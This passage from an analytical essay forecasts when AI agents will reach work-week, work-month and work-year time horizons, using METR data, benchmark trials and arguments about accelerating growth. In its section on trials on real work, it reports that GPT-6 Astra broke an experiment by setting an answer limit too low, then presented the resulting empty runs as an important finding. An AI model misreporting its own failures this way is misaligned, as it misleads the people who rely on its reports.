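Demonstrations on large software projects also avoid the 30-hour ceiling. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than she would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. In March, she thought agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on such precisely specified tasks.

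Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark uses coding tasks of similar length and is more systematic than a collection of demonstrations. It can show whether agents complete weeks of programming, but its results would be a poor starting point for extrapolating METR's trend. METR's tasks are less precisely specified, and Greenblatt estimates that horizons are at least 20 times longer on the most favorable software tasks, which suggests how large the difference could be. Adding a MirrorCode result to METR's earlier measurements would make a change in the type of task look like several extra doublings of the time horizon.

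### Trials on real work

AI companies have begun to publish results on tasks their own employees give to models. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on these tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% horizon on real work, and gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google. Converting the same models' index scores gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer.

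Some of this gap could come from whose times are used as the human baseline. On a few real issues, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If the companies' human times are for employees who know the code, a difference of that size would reduce the unexplained gap to a factor of between two and eight. Some of the tasks employees set may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If a tenth of them were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten its measured horizon considerably. But neither point eliminates the gap, and agents do seem to be much less reliable on ordinary company work than one would expect from METR's chart.

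In a similar test, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models five categories of task from Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

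*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial in November with six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the employee standard. This is good evidence that agents can't yet take over Epoch's research, but it doesn't give a horizon, because a score of 65% doesn't correspond to a task length. Epoch also drops tasks once models can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping such tasks, the average score could stay well below 100% even as models take over more of the work.

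### How errors in human times affect a forecast

Since METR's new human times are mostly estimates, a forecaster should consider what happens if they are all wrong in the same direction. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, such an error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Applied to a reported horizon of one work week, that gives the following range:

| True 50% horizon | Doublings to a work month | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
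| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 hours | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 92 hours | 0.9 | 3 months | 6 months |

An error of this kind does not change the doubling time. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the ratio between any two models' horizons is still correct. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in the reanalysis. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, so most of the uncertainty in METR's published intervals has other causes, chiefly the small number of tasks.

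The doubling time does change if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, those people's times would be too short, recent horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

The move from measured to estimated times could have the opposite effect. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and growth from there to 40 hours is three doublings. If experts overestimated all the new, longer tasks by a factor of two, the true horizon would be 20 hours, only two doublings from five. An apparent doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 5.4 months. A forecast based on the estimates would start too high and rise too fast, and the true wait for a horizon of one work month would be about 17 months instead of seven. Software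 projects often take longer than people expect, so the experts may just as well have underestimated the times. Only timing people on some of the long tasks would show which error, if either, they made.

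## Published dates for week-long, month-long and year-long horizons

Published projections for when AI agents will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success range from early 2027 to mid-2031. Most of that spread comes from how many years of past models are included in the trend. Fits that go back to 2019 give dates from mid-2028 on, and fits that start in 2024 give dates in the first half of 2027.

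The table compares the main projections. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives the widest set of dates, using METR's data to judge when companies might write their own software instead of buying it. METR's January 2026 revision gives doubling times but no dates, so the dates in those rows start from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by then. It came out in late November 2025 and had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The tenfold row has the same starting point. Italics mark figures calculated with the formula where the source gives none.

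| Projection | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Success rate | Work week | Work month | Work year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | 6.8 months | 50% | *spring 2028* | mid-2029 | *mid-2031* |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2024–2025 | about 4 months | 50% | *mid-2026* | early 2027 | *spring 2028* |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 6.5 months | 50% | *June 2027* | *July 2028* | *June 2030* |
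| METR, January 2026 | 2023–2025 | 4.3 months | 50% | *December 2026* | *September 2027* | *December 2028* |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024–2025 | 2.9 months | 50% | *August 2026* | *February 2027* | *December 2027* |
| Tenfold growth a year, February 2026 | 2024–2025 | about 3.5 months | 50% | *September 2026* | *May 2027* | *May 2028* |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 2019–2026 | *about 6 months* | 50% | November 2027 | November 2028 | *2030* |
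| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 2023–2026 | 4.2 months | 50% | December 2026 | September 2027 | *December 2028* |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 2019–2026 | *about 7 months* | 80% | *mid-2029* | August 2030 | August 2032 |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 2023–2026 | *about 4.5 months* | 80% | *late 2027* | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Formula applied to METR's November 2026 figures | recent models | 3.6 months | 50% | September 2026 (measured) | *April 2027* | *May 2028* |

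### The 2025 projection and its 10,000 perturbations

Kwa and colleagues give slightly inconsistent date ranges for the one-month horizon. The introduction to their paper gives mid-2028 to mid-2031, while later sections give an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029.

The interval comes from a sensitivity analysis. For each source of noise, the researchers randomly altered their data 10,000 times, refitted the trend each time and recorded the date when it reached 167 hours. In some tests, they drew a new sample of tasks, runs or models from the original ones, so some appeared more than once and others dropped out. In another, they multiplied each task's human time by a random factor based on how much people's times had varied. They also tried ten combinations of settings for the curve fit.

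None of this moved the date much, because most such errors shift every model's horizon together. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the doubling time. The central estimate implies that the trend line was at about one hour in early 2025, which is 7.4 doublings short of a work month. Those doublings take 3.4 years at the low end of the paper's confidence interval for the doubling time (166 days) and 4.9 years at the high end (240 days).

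Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to a possible change in the trend and to differences between METR's tasks and real work, but the perturbations include neither. Their interval therefore describes how precisely the 2019–2025 data determine a straight line, and is much too narrow to use as a forecast.

METR's post announcing the trend was less precise and probably more realistic. METR was fairly confident only that horizons double between one and four times a year. From a one-hour horizon in early 2025, those rates give a one-month horizon between the beginning of 2027 and the middle of 2032.

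### Why recent models bring the date forward

When METR fitted the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, the projected date for a one-month horizon moved about 2.5 years earlier. Most of this shift comes from the shorter doubling time. With 7.4 doublings to go, doubling every 4 months instead of every 6.8 brings the date forward by about 21 months. The rest probably comes from a higher starting level, because the newest models lay above the long-run trend. For example, o3 was so far above it that Kwa and colleagues put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.6%.

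They nevertheless had little confidence in the shorter trend because it rested on only seven models. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real coding problems, the time horizon grew even faster, doubling about every 70 days. But METR suspected that the human times for those problems exaggerated the growth, because they leave out the time a person needs to get to know the code, which is a much larger share of a short task than of a long one.

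When METR re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged task set in January 2026, the long-run doubling time hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. The horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

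The measured pace of recent progress depends noticeably on which tasks METR uses. Revising the task set shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth, a larger change than any ErnestScribbler got from uncertainty in human completion times. METR considers the new set better overall, but thinks it probably reflects a slightly different underlying trend.

The choice of years used to estimate the doubling time matters more. Starting from Opus 4.5, the doubling time since 2024 gives a one-month horizon in February 2027. The long-run doubling time, from the same organization's data, gives July 2028, which is 17 months later.

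By February 2026, some forecasters were summarizing the recent trend as tenfold growth in time horizons a year, or a doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate, agents would reach a horizon of six work months in early 2028. Not all of these forecasters expected the pace to last.

Malo and colleagues repeated the extrapolation in October with models released up to April 2026. They fitted one line starting in 2019 and another starting in 2023, extended both, and resampled the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates for reaching a given horizon. The line from 2023 reaches a horizon of one work month in September 2027, with a 90% range of April 2027 to February 2028. That range accounts only for variation between models, not for the choice of tasks, which Kwa and colleagues did include, or for any change in the trend.

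By then, recent progress had begun to raise the long-run line too. The slower line reaches a one-week horizon at 50% success in November 2027 and a one-month horizon in November 2028, which implies a doubling roughly every six months. Requiring 80% success delays the one-month horizon by a year on the faster line and by 21 months on the slower one.

### Dates from the latest measurement

METR's November update allows a projection to start later than any of these did, from the work-week horizon that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. The projection should start on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released the model, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach a work month in April 2027 and a work year in May 2028.

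The next table shows how the dates change if the human times are too long or too short by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, at both the recent pace and the original long-run pace.

| True horizon in September 2026 | Work month, 3.6 months per doubling | Work month, 7 months per doubling | Work year, 3.6 months per doubling | Work year, 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 hours | August 2027 | July 2028 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
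| 40 hours | April 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 92 hours | December 2026 | March 2027 | January 2028 | April 2029 |

The one-month horizon falls between December 2026 and July 2028, and the one-year horizon between January 2028 and August 2030. The latest date in each range requires both that the current horizon is less than half the reported one and that growth immediately slows to about half its recent pace. A date in 2027 for the one-month horizon therefore seems much more likely than one in 2028.

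These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is again about a fifth as long, it was eight hours in September 2026. At the fast pace, it would reach a work month in December 2027 and a work year in January 2029. Those dates are nine months and a year earlier, respectively, than the faster dates from Malo and colleagues, whose data did not include the September models.

### How the projections have held up

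Agents have reached only the shortest of the three horizons, the work week, so only the dates published for that length can be tested directly so far. Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend predicted a one-week horizon in spring 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which reached that horizon, came out more than a year and a half earlier. METR also wrote in March 2025 that agents would manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. GPT-6 Astra came out half a year before that window began.

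The projections based on recent models were much more accurate. The 2024–2025 trend in the original paper implied a one-week horizon in mid-2026, and METR's 89-day doubling time implied August 2026. The fit METR trusted least in 2025, because it was based on so few models, has so far been the most accurate. Even Malo and colleagues' faster trend line gave December 2026, although a model with a one-week horizon was already on sale when their paper appeared.

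They had found the same pattern in their own test. They fitted a line to the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with eight leading models released later. All eight were above the line, and the median one had a horizon 3.6 times as long as predicted, which is almost two doublings. They caution that METR's choice of models and tasks could have contributed to this.

The fast fits succeed only if the September measurement is roughly right. A rise from 5.3 hours in late November 2025 to 40 hours in early September 2026 is one doubling every 3.2 months. If the November measurement was accurate but the true September horizon was 17 hours, the doubling time was 5.5 months, which is closer to the long-run trend than to the 89-day one.

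The same uncertainty affects the 2025 projection for the one-month horizon, whose original interval begins in mid-2028. For the horizon to arrive no earlier than that, growth from 40 hours would have to slow to a doubling every 10 or 11 months, while a doubling time just under seven months would be enough from 17 hours.

Forecasts made for the end of 2026 were also too low. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In an informal poll in late 2025, METR staff gave an average probability of 29% to a horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached Cotra's 80th percentile with almost four months of the year left.

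By March, Cotra had raised her guess to over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

At 3.6 months per doubling, the leading horizon will be about 85 hours on 31 December. That is three and a half times her January median and a little below her March guess, but it could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put it as low as 37 hours or as high as nearly 200. METR may not be able to determine which of her two forecasts was closer.

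Cotra was right not to take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Taken at face value, the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implied a doubling about every two months, which would have produced a horizon of more than 100 hours by September. From Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon actually doubled about every four months. Two consecutive models are too few to estimate a pace from, even though these two correctly showed that the old trend was too slow.

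## How the assumed shape of the curve changes the date

The projections above assume a constant doubling time. If the doubling time changes, the dates for more distant targets shift more. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, a moderate speedup or slowdown moves the date of reaching a one-month horizon by a few months, but it can move the date for a one-year horizon by almost two years.

### What published intervals leave out

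When a forecaster fits a curve to past horizons, noisy data can make the estimated slope or starting level wrong (parameter uncertainty), or the horizon may follow a different kind of curve altogether (model uncertainty). Most published intervals come from refitting the same kind of curve to resampled data, so they cover only parameter uncertainty.

METR's confidence intervals for the doubling time don't allow for a change of pace. The interval is 162 to 223 days for the period since 2019 (on its original tasks) and 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 (on the enlarged set), and the two don't overlap. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time moves by less than 10% has the same limitation.

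Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gave each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty that rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, then tried four curves for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and an S-curve levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different dates for horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss uses the 125-year horizon as a possible threshold for the Automated Coder.

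| Growth of ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
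| S-curve | almost never | – | almost never | – |

For both targets, the quadratic and the power law give central dates earlier than the straight line's entire 95% interval. The data support all three curves about equally, but someone who fitted only the straight line would have considered the other curves' central dates very unlikely. The gaps between the curves are more informative than the dates themselves, which are about a year later than METR's own horizons imply at the same 4.3-month doubling time.

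With METR's older models included, the curves still fit about equally well, though Moss noticed a kink in the data that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, but the data hardly changed the range initially assumed for that date.

### Why METR fits an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the time horizons of 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year, an exponential multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year, and a hyperbola grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), while the other two fitted poorly. This is strong evidence against linear growth, but weak evidence about whether growth is accelerating mildly.

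Kwa and colleagues avoided curves with more parameters, because with only 12 models these would probably have fitted the noise. One candidate was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. When the acceleration is small, this curve is almost identical to an ordinary exponential, so both fit the same data.

A logistic curve has a similar problem. It starts like an exponential and later levels off at a ceiling, and METR says it has seen no sign of leveling off. With data only from the early part of the curve, small differences in the measurements produce wildly different ceilings. A property of the logistic curve explains why:

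logistic horizon / exponential horizon = 1 − (logistic horizon / ceiling)

When the horizon is at 1% of its ceiling, it is only 1% below the exponential it first followed, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction, and the gap doesn't get that large until the horizon reaches half its ceiling. A 40-hour horizon would be 24% below the exponential if the ceiling were one work month, and 2% below if it were one work year. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the error bars suggest, but a horizon about to stall just short of a work month would still look much like one about to pass it.

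In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, after which yearly gains shrink, was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the best models then had horizons of about two hours, so the implied ceiling was around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in their data, already had a horizon of about five hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about ten times the implied ceiling.

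The fit put the ceiling so low partly because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. With squared minutes, a 20% miss on a three-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 20% miss on a three-minute one. A few recent models therefore determined almost the whole curve, and the growth in their horizons over a single year looked close to a straight line.

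Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the newer technique of training it to reason step by step. In this model, growth can look exponential as long as a new technique takes off while an older one levels off. The fitted model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. The September measurement of 40 hours was well above both curves, and would be even if the true horizon were 17 hours. Ge and colleagues had called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their failed ceiling is good evidence of that fragility, since it shows that a curve can fit past data closely and still be wrong by a factor of ten within a year.

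### One trend or two

Two straight lines that meet in early 2024 can also describe the past trend. The essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before then and have grown about tenfold a year since. METR's choice of coding tasks could have produced the change, but progress on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

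The essay's author expected growth to return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Even a temporary speedup would have a lasting effect. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months, and that ratio would persist if the seven-month pace then resumed.

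The speedup may also have been gradual. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Gradual acceleration should keep shortening the doubling time, whereas a single jump should leave it steady afterward. METR's later figures are weak evidence for a single jump, because the doubling time has not obviously shortened further. It was 89 days for models from 2024 and 2025, and about 110 days in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. But METR used different tasks for the two figures, and a change of tasks alone had already shortened its recent doubling times by about a fifth.

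The pattern also depends on the success rate. A commenter on the essay thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, grown rapidly up to o3 and then returned to its earlier slope. Another commenter replied that the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown of this kind.

### Four curves from 16 hours

Suppose that the best agent has a 16-hour horizon, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The wait for n doublings is then a geometric series:

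wait = 3.6 months × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

At a constant pace (r = 1), the wait is 3.6 × n months, where n is 3.4 for a work month and 7.0 for a work year. The table compares a constant pace with doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before (r = 0.9) or 20% more (r = 1.2), and with an immediate return to seven-month doublings. The last two columns apply the same four curves to GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon in September 2026.

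| Shape | Work month from 16 hours | Work year from 16 hours | Work month from 40 hours | Work year from 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, 3.6 months | 12 months | 25 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 11 months | 19 months | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Each doubling 20% longer | 15 months | 46 months | May 2027 | May 2029 |
| Constant, 7 months | 24 months | 49 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |

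Acceleration brings the one-month horizon forward by only about a month, because the first few doublings take nearly as long as they would at a constant pace. By the seventh doubling, the change has compounded. That doubling takes 1.9 months if each is 10% shorter and almost 11 months if each is 20% longer. (With r = 0.9, all further doublings together take 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite.)

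The date for a time horizon of one work month therefore depends much more on the current pace than on whether that pace is changing. A gradual slowdown would delay a horizon of one work year almost as much as an immediate return to the old pace, and a later return would delay it less. If the fast pace lasted one more year and seven-month doublings followed, agents would still reach the work-month horizon in about 12 months, and the work-year horizon in about 37.

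New measurements would take a while to show which curve is right. After 12 months, the horizon would be about 160 hours at a constant pace, 230 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 110 hours if each took 20% more. Both alternatives are within a factor of 1.5 of the constant-pace figure, which is less than METR's usual error in either direction. One new model would probably not be enough for METR to tell the three curves apart, even around the time the horizon reached one month. The one-year horizon, for which the curves give different dates, would still be in the future.

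### How the measuring scale affects the shape

A horizon can also speed up or slow down without any change in the pace of AI progress, because a doubling of human time doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that it does. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, using a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty:

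log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the AI system's ability and β sets how steeply success falls with difficulty. The spline f can bend but never goes down, so longer tasks are never easier on average. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a version of METR's. All 26 systems share the same f, so it describes the tasks rather than any one system. In March, METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each system, but this did not improve its predictions.

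Nguyen and Fithian tested the formula above and a more elaborate version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. They repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the fitted curves nearly coincide, so the correction hardly changes recent horizons.

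The fitted spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes of human time and nearly straight elsewhere. In the flat stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. If ability rose steadily, the true horizon would rise quickly as models passed through this stretch and then grow more slowly, so part of the curve's shape would come from measuring ability in human time.

METR's published trend is smoother than that, apparently by luck. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and plotted them over METR's horizons, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons were closer to these scores than to the corrected horizons. By assuming a straight line, METR seems to have tracked general ability on its tasks more closely than it tracked the horizon itself. The flat stretch is also unlikely to explain the faster growth since 2024, because the ability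 scores follow the same path as METR's horizons.

For longer tasks, the way difficulty increases with task length could affect the date as much as a change in AI progress would. Suppose ability keeps rising at the rate that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months. If each doubling of task length beyond 16 hours added half as much difficulty as before, the horizon would double every 1.8 months and reach a work month in six months. If each doubling added twice as much difficulty, reaching a work month would take 24 months, the same as at the old seven-month doubling time.

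Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at 30 hours, so we cannot tell from them which of these is closer to the truth. Fitting the same kind of spline to METR's longer November tasks could help, but if errors in the estimated human times grew with task length, they would also bend the spline.

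## The case that each doubling gets easier

METR has no measurements for tasks that take a person a year, so forecasters who expect horizon growth to speed up rely mostly on arguments about what such tasks require. They may mean that each doubling of the horizon needs less effective compute than the one before, because of the structure of long tasks. Or they may mean that AI helps build its successors, so effective compute grows faster and each doubling takes fewer months, even if it needs as much effective compute as the one before.

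Doublings of the time horizon can get easier without coming faster. Suppose one doubling takes a tenfold increase in effective compute and the next takes only an eightfold increase. If spending slows so that both increases take the same time, METR's chart still shows a straight line. An upward bend in the chart could come from either easier doublings or faster research.

The arguments below concern the claim about tasks, which the AI Futures Model expresses as its doubling difficulty growth factor. A factor below 1 means that each doubling is easier than the last. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising the factor from its default of 0.92 to 1 moved the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings meant to match AI 2027, raising it from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

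### General AI and the infinite horizon

Kwa and colleagues include a short argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. It has three premises:

1. A general AI could complete every task that expert humans can, however long, at some success rate such as 80%. Its 80% horizon would therefore be infinite.
2. Someone will build such an AI on a finite date.
3. A horizon that doubles at a constant pace is still finite on every date.

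The conclusion follows, but the second premise comes close to assuming it. If general AI requires an infinite horizon, years of steady exponential growth are also evidence that current methods won't produce it. The argument also doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reached a century before accelerating, which would leave the dates for one month and one year unchanged. The argument isn't a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, because someone who thought a one-year horizon was enough can keep the same date, and requiring an infinite horizon instead adds a later milestone.

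The first premise is doubtful too, because people don't have infinite horizons by METR's definition. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of about an hour, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes to their unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extrapolates the testers' success rate to 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones.

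Better motivation would raise those figures, but experts also fail at much of the work that takes years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, after many other mathematicians had failed. METR times only successful attempts, so by its method the proof would count as a seven-year task, although hardly any mathematician could have finished it that fast. An AI that succeeded at half of such tasks would probably already be better than people, even though its horizon was still finite. This supports the earlier objection that a ten-year horizon would be enough.

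Kokotajlo's answer is to compare AI with people instead of with a fixed success rate. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, he defended a toy model in which people and AI both do better the longer they work. The AI starts ahead but gains less from each extra hour, so the person overtakes it at a certain task length:

crossover = AI's head start / (human gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

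An AI that starts 10 points ahead of a human and gains 1 point an hour to the human's 2 stays ahead for 10 hours. If it gains 1.9 points an hour, it stays ahead for 100 hours, and if it gains 1.99, for 1,000. At 2 points an hour, it stays ahead forever. Steady improvements in the AI's hourly gain therefore delay the crossover by larger and larger amounts.

The commenter debating Kokotajlo objected that METR gives agents a fixed budget and doesn't measure how they improve with time, and that both people and AI eventually stop improving. Kokotajlo agreed that the lines should flatten but said that curved lines give the same qualitative result. He also conceded that assuming exponential growth and setting a lower target was reasonable.

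*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to estimate the crossover, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's testers. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The crossover doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's horizon over the same period. A curve that becomes infinite at a finite date fitted the crossover much better than an exponential did, but an exponential fitted METR's own horizon slightly better. The comparison was sensitive to which models it included.

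By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was falling with task length about as slowly as the testers' did, which would put its crossover near infinity. But Opus 4.5 was plainly not a general AI. The testers often gave up, so an infinite crossover on METR's tasks is poor evidence about when AI will outperform committed experts on work that takes months.

### Faulty tasks and rare errors

Even a perfect agent would fail at a task with contradictory instructions or a broken scoring program, and longer tasks are more likely to contain such faults. If each week of work added a 2% chance of a fatal fault, a perfect agent would fail at 20% of 11-week tasks and half of 34-week tasks, so its 80% horizon could not exceed 11 weeks.

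In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, discusses this and the other arguments for acceleration with forecasters. One of them, from the AI Futures Project, suggested imagining a flawless set of tasks of every length, on which a general AI would have an infinite time horizon.

The reply was that almost any complex system makes rare mistakes. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would complete all ten out of ten only about 90% of the time, and an ordinary ten-million-year project is probably harder than ten separate million-year ones. The forecaster called this the main reason to doubt that horizons become infinite, but found it "pretty crazy" that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail beyond some task length. Neither side had evidence about tasks that long, and a forecast of one-month or one-year horizons doesn't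 depend on who is right.

### Fewer new skills for longer tasks

*Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people handle a long project by dividing it into stages, remembering what they have done, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Someone who can do this for a year needs few further skills to do it for ten. The AI Futures Project therefore expects going from one second to one day to require more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both lengthen the horizon about 100,000-fold.

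This argument has three assumptions: agents fail at longer tasks because they lack particular skills, each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last, and agents acquire skills at a steady rate as effective compute grows. If going from one-hour to two-hour tasks takes 100 new skills and each later doubling takes 10% fewer than the one before, going from one work year to two takes only about 31. That doubling would therefore need less than a third as much progress as the first.

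This seems true of people. An employer can tell from a week's trial whether someone will do well in a job for years. But agents can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs, so success on short tasks predicts success on long ones much less well for agents than for people.

Hilton doubts that any set of skills lets people do projects of arbitrary length. A project that takes ten million years of human work may be much harder than ten projects of a million years each, because someone has to combine ten intricate parts. Hilton compares the argument to a prediction that once chess programs were good at tactics, they would gain 100 rating points more easily from 3400 than from 2400, which hasn't happened.

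The AI Futures forecaster rejected the analogy because a rating of 3400 is far above any human's and perhaps close to the limit of how well chess can be played. The forecaster thought an AI that could do a million years of human work would be about as good as the best humans, and one that could do ten million years' worth would be only very slightly better. The forecaster found it "extremely unintuitive" that going from one million years to ten million should take as much effective compute as going from one hour to ten. This is an intuition about tasks nobody has attempted, and the forecaster agreed that the argument needed more careful development.

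Hilton's positive case for exponential growth is based on how agents are trained. An agent that learns from the results of its work gets feedback half as often if its tasks are twice as long, so training it should take about twice as much computation. If computation grows exponentially, so does the horizon. Cotra's formula makes the same assumption, although her Dota example counts against it. Hilton calls the step from the AI's training horizon to human working time "a speculative assumption."

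### Measured difficulty

Each doubling of task length should add less difficulty if longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills, but existing measurements don't show this. On Nguyen and Fithian's spline, the doublings between 30 minutes and five hours added more difficulty than the ones just before them. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss found little curvature in the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which means each doubling added about the same difficulty.

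*BRIDGE* (2026) reached a similar result using several benchmarks. It estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long people took. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, so a steady gain in ability produces exponential growth in the horizon. The 50% horizon doubled about every six months.

These results count against the idea that the effect is already visible at a few hours. But a trend that is straight up to 30 hours could still bend at 300, so the results are much weaker evidence about tasks that take months or years, where the new skills might run out.

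Progress outside METR's usual tasks is slightly more compatible with the argument. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the growth of time horizons in every domain it examined was consistent with an exponential or slightly faster trend, and that no domain was slowing. Doubling times ranged from about three months in competition mathematics to about 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software.

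AI's progress in mathematics has since made Hilton less sure of his position. He cites Noam Brown of OpenAI, who estimated that AI went from solving problems that take a good mathematician five seconds to ones that take a minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes, in steps about a year apart. Another tenfold step would have led to problems that take about 15 hours. Brown thought AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, in 2028, but AI solved one in 2026. Hilton wrote that careful measurements confirming faster-than-exponential growth in mathematics would be substantial evidence against his position.

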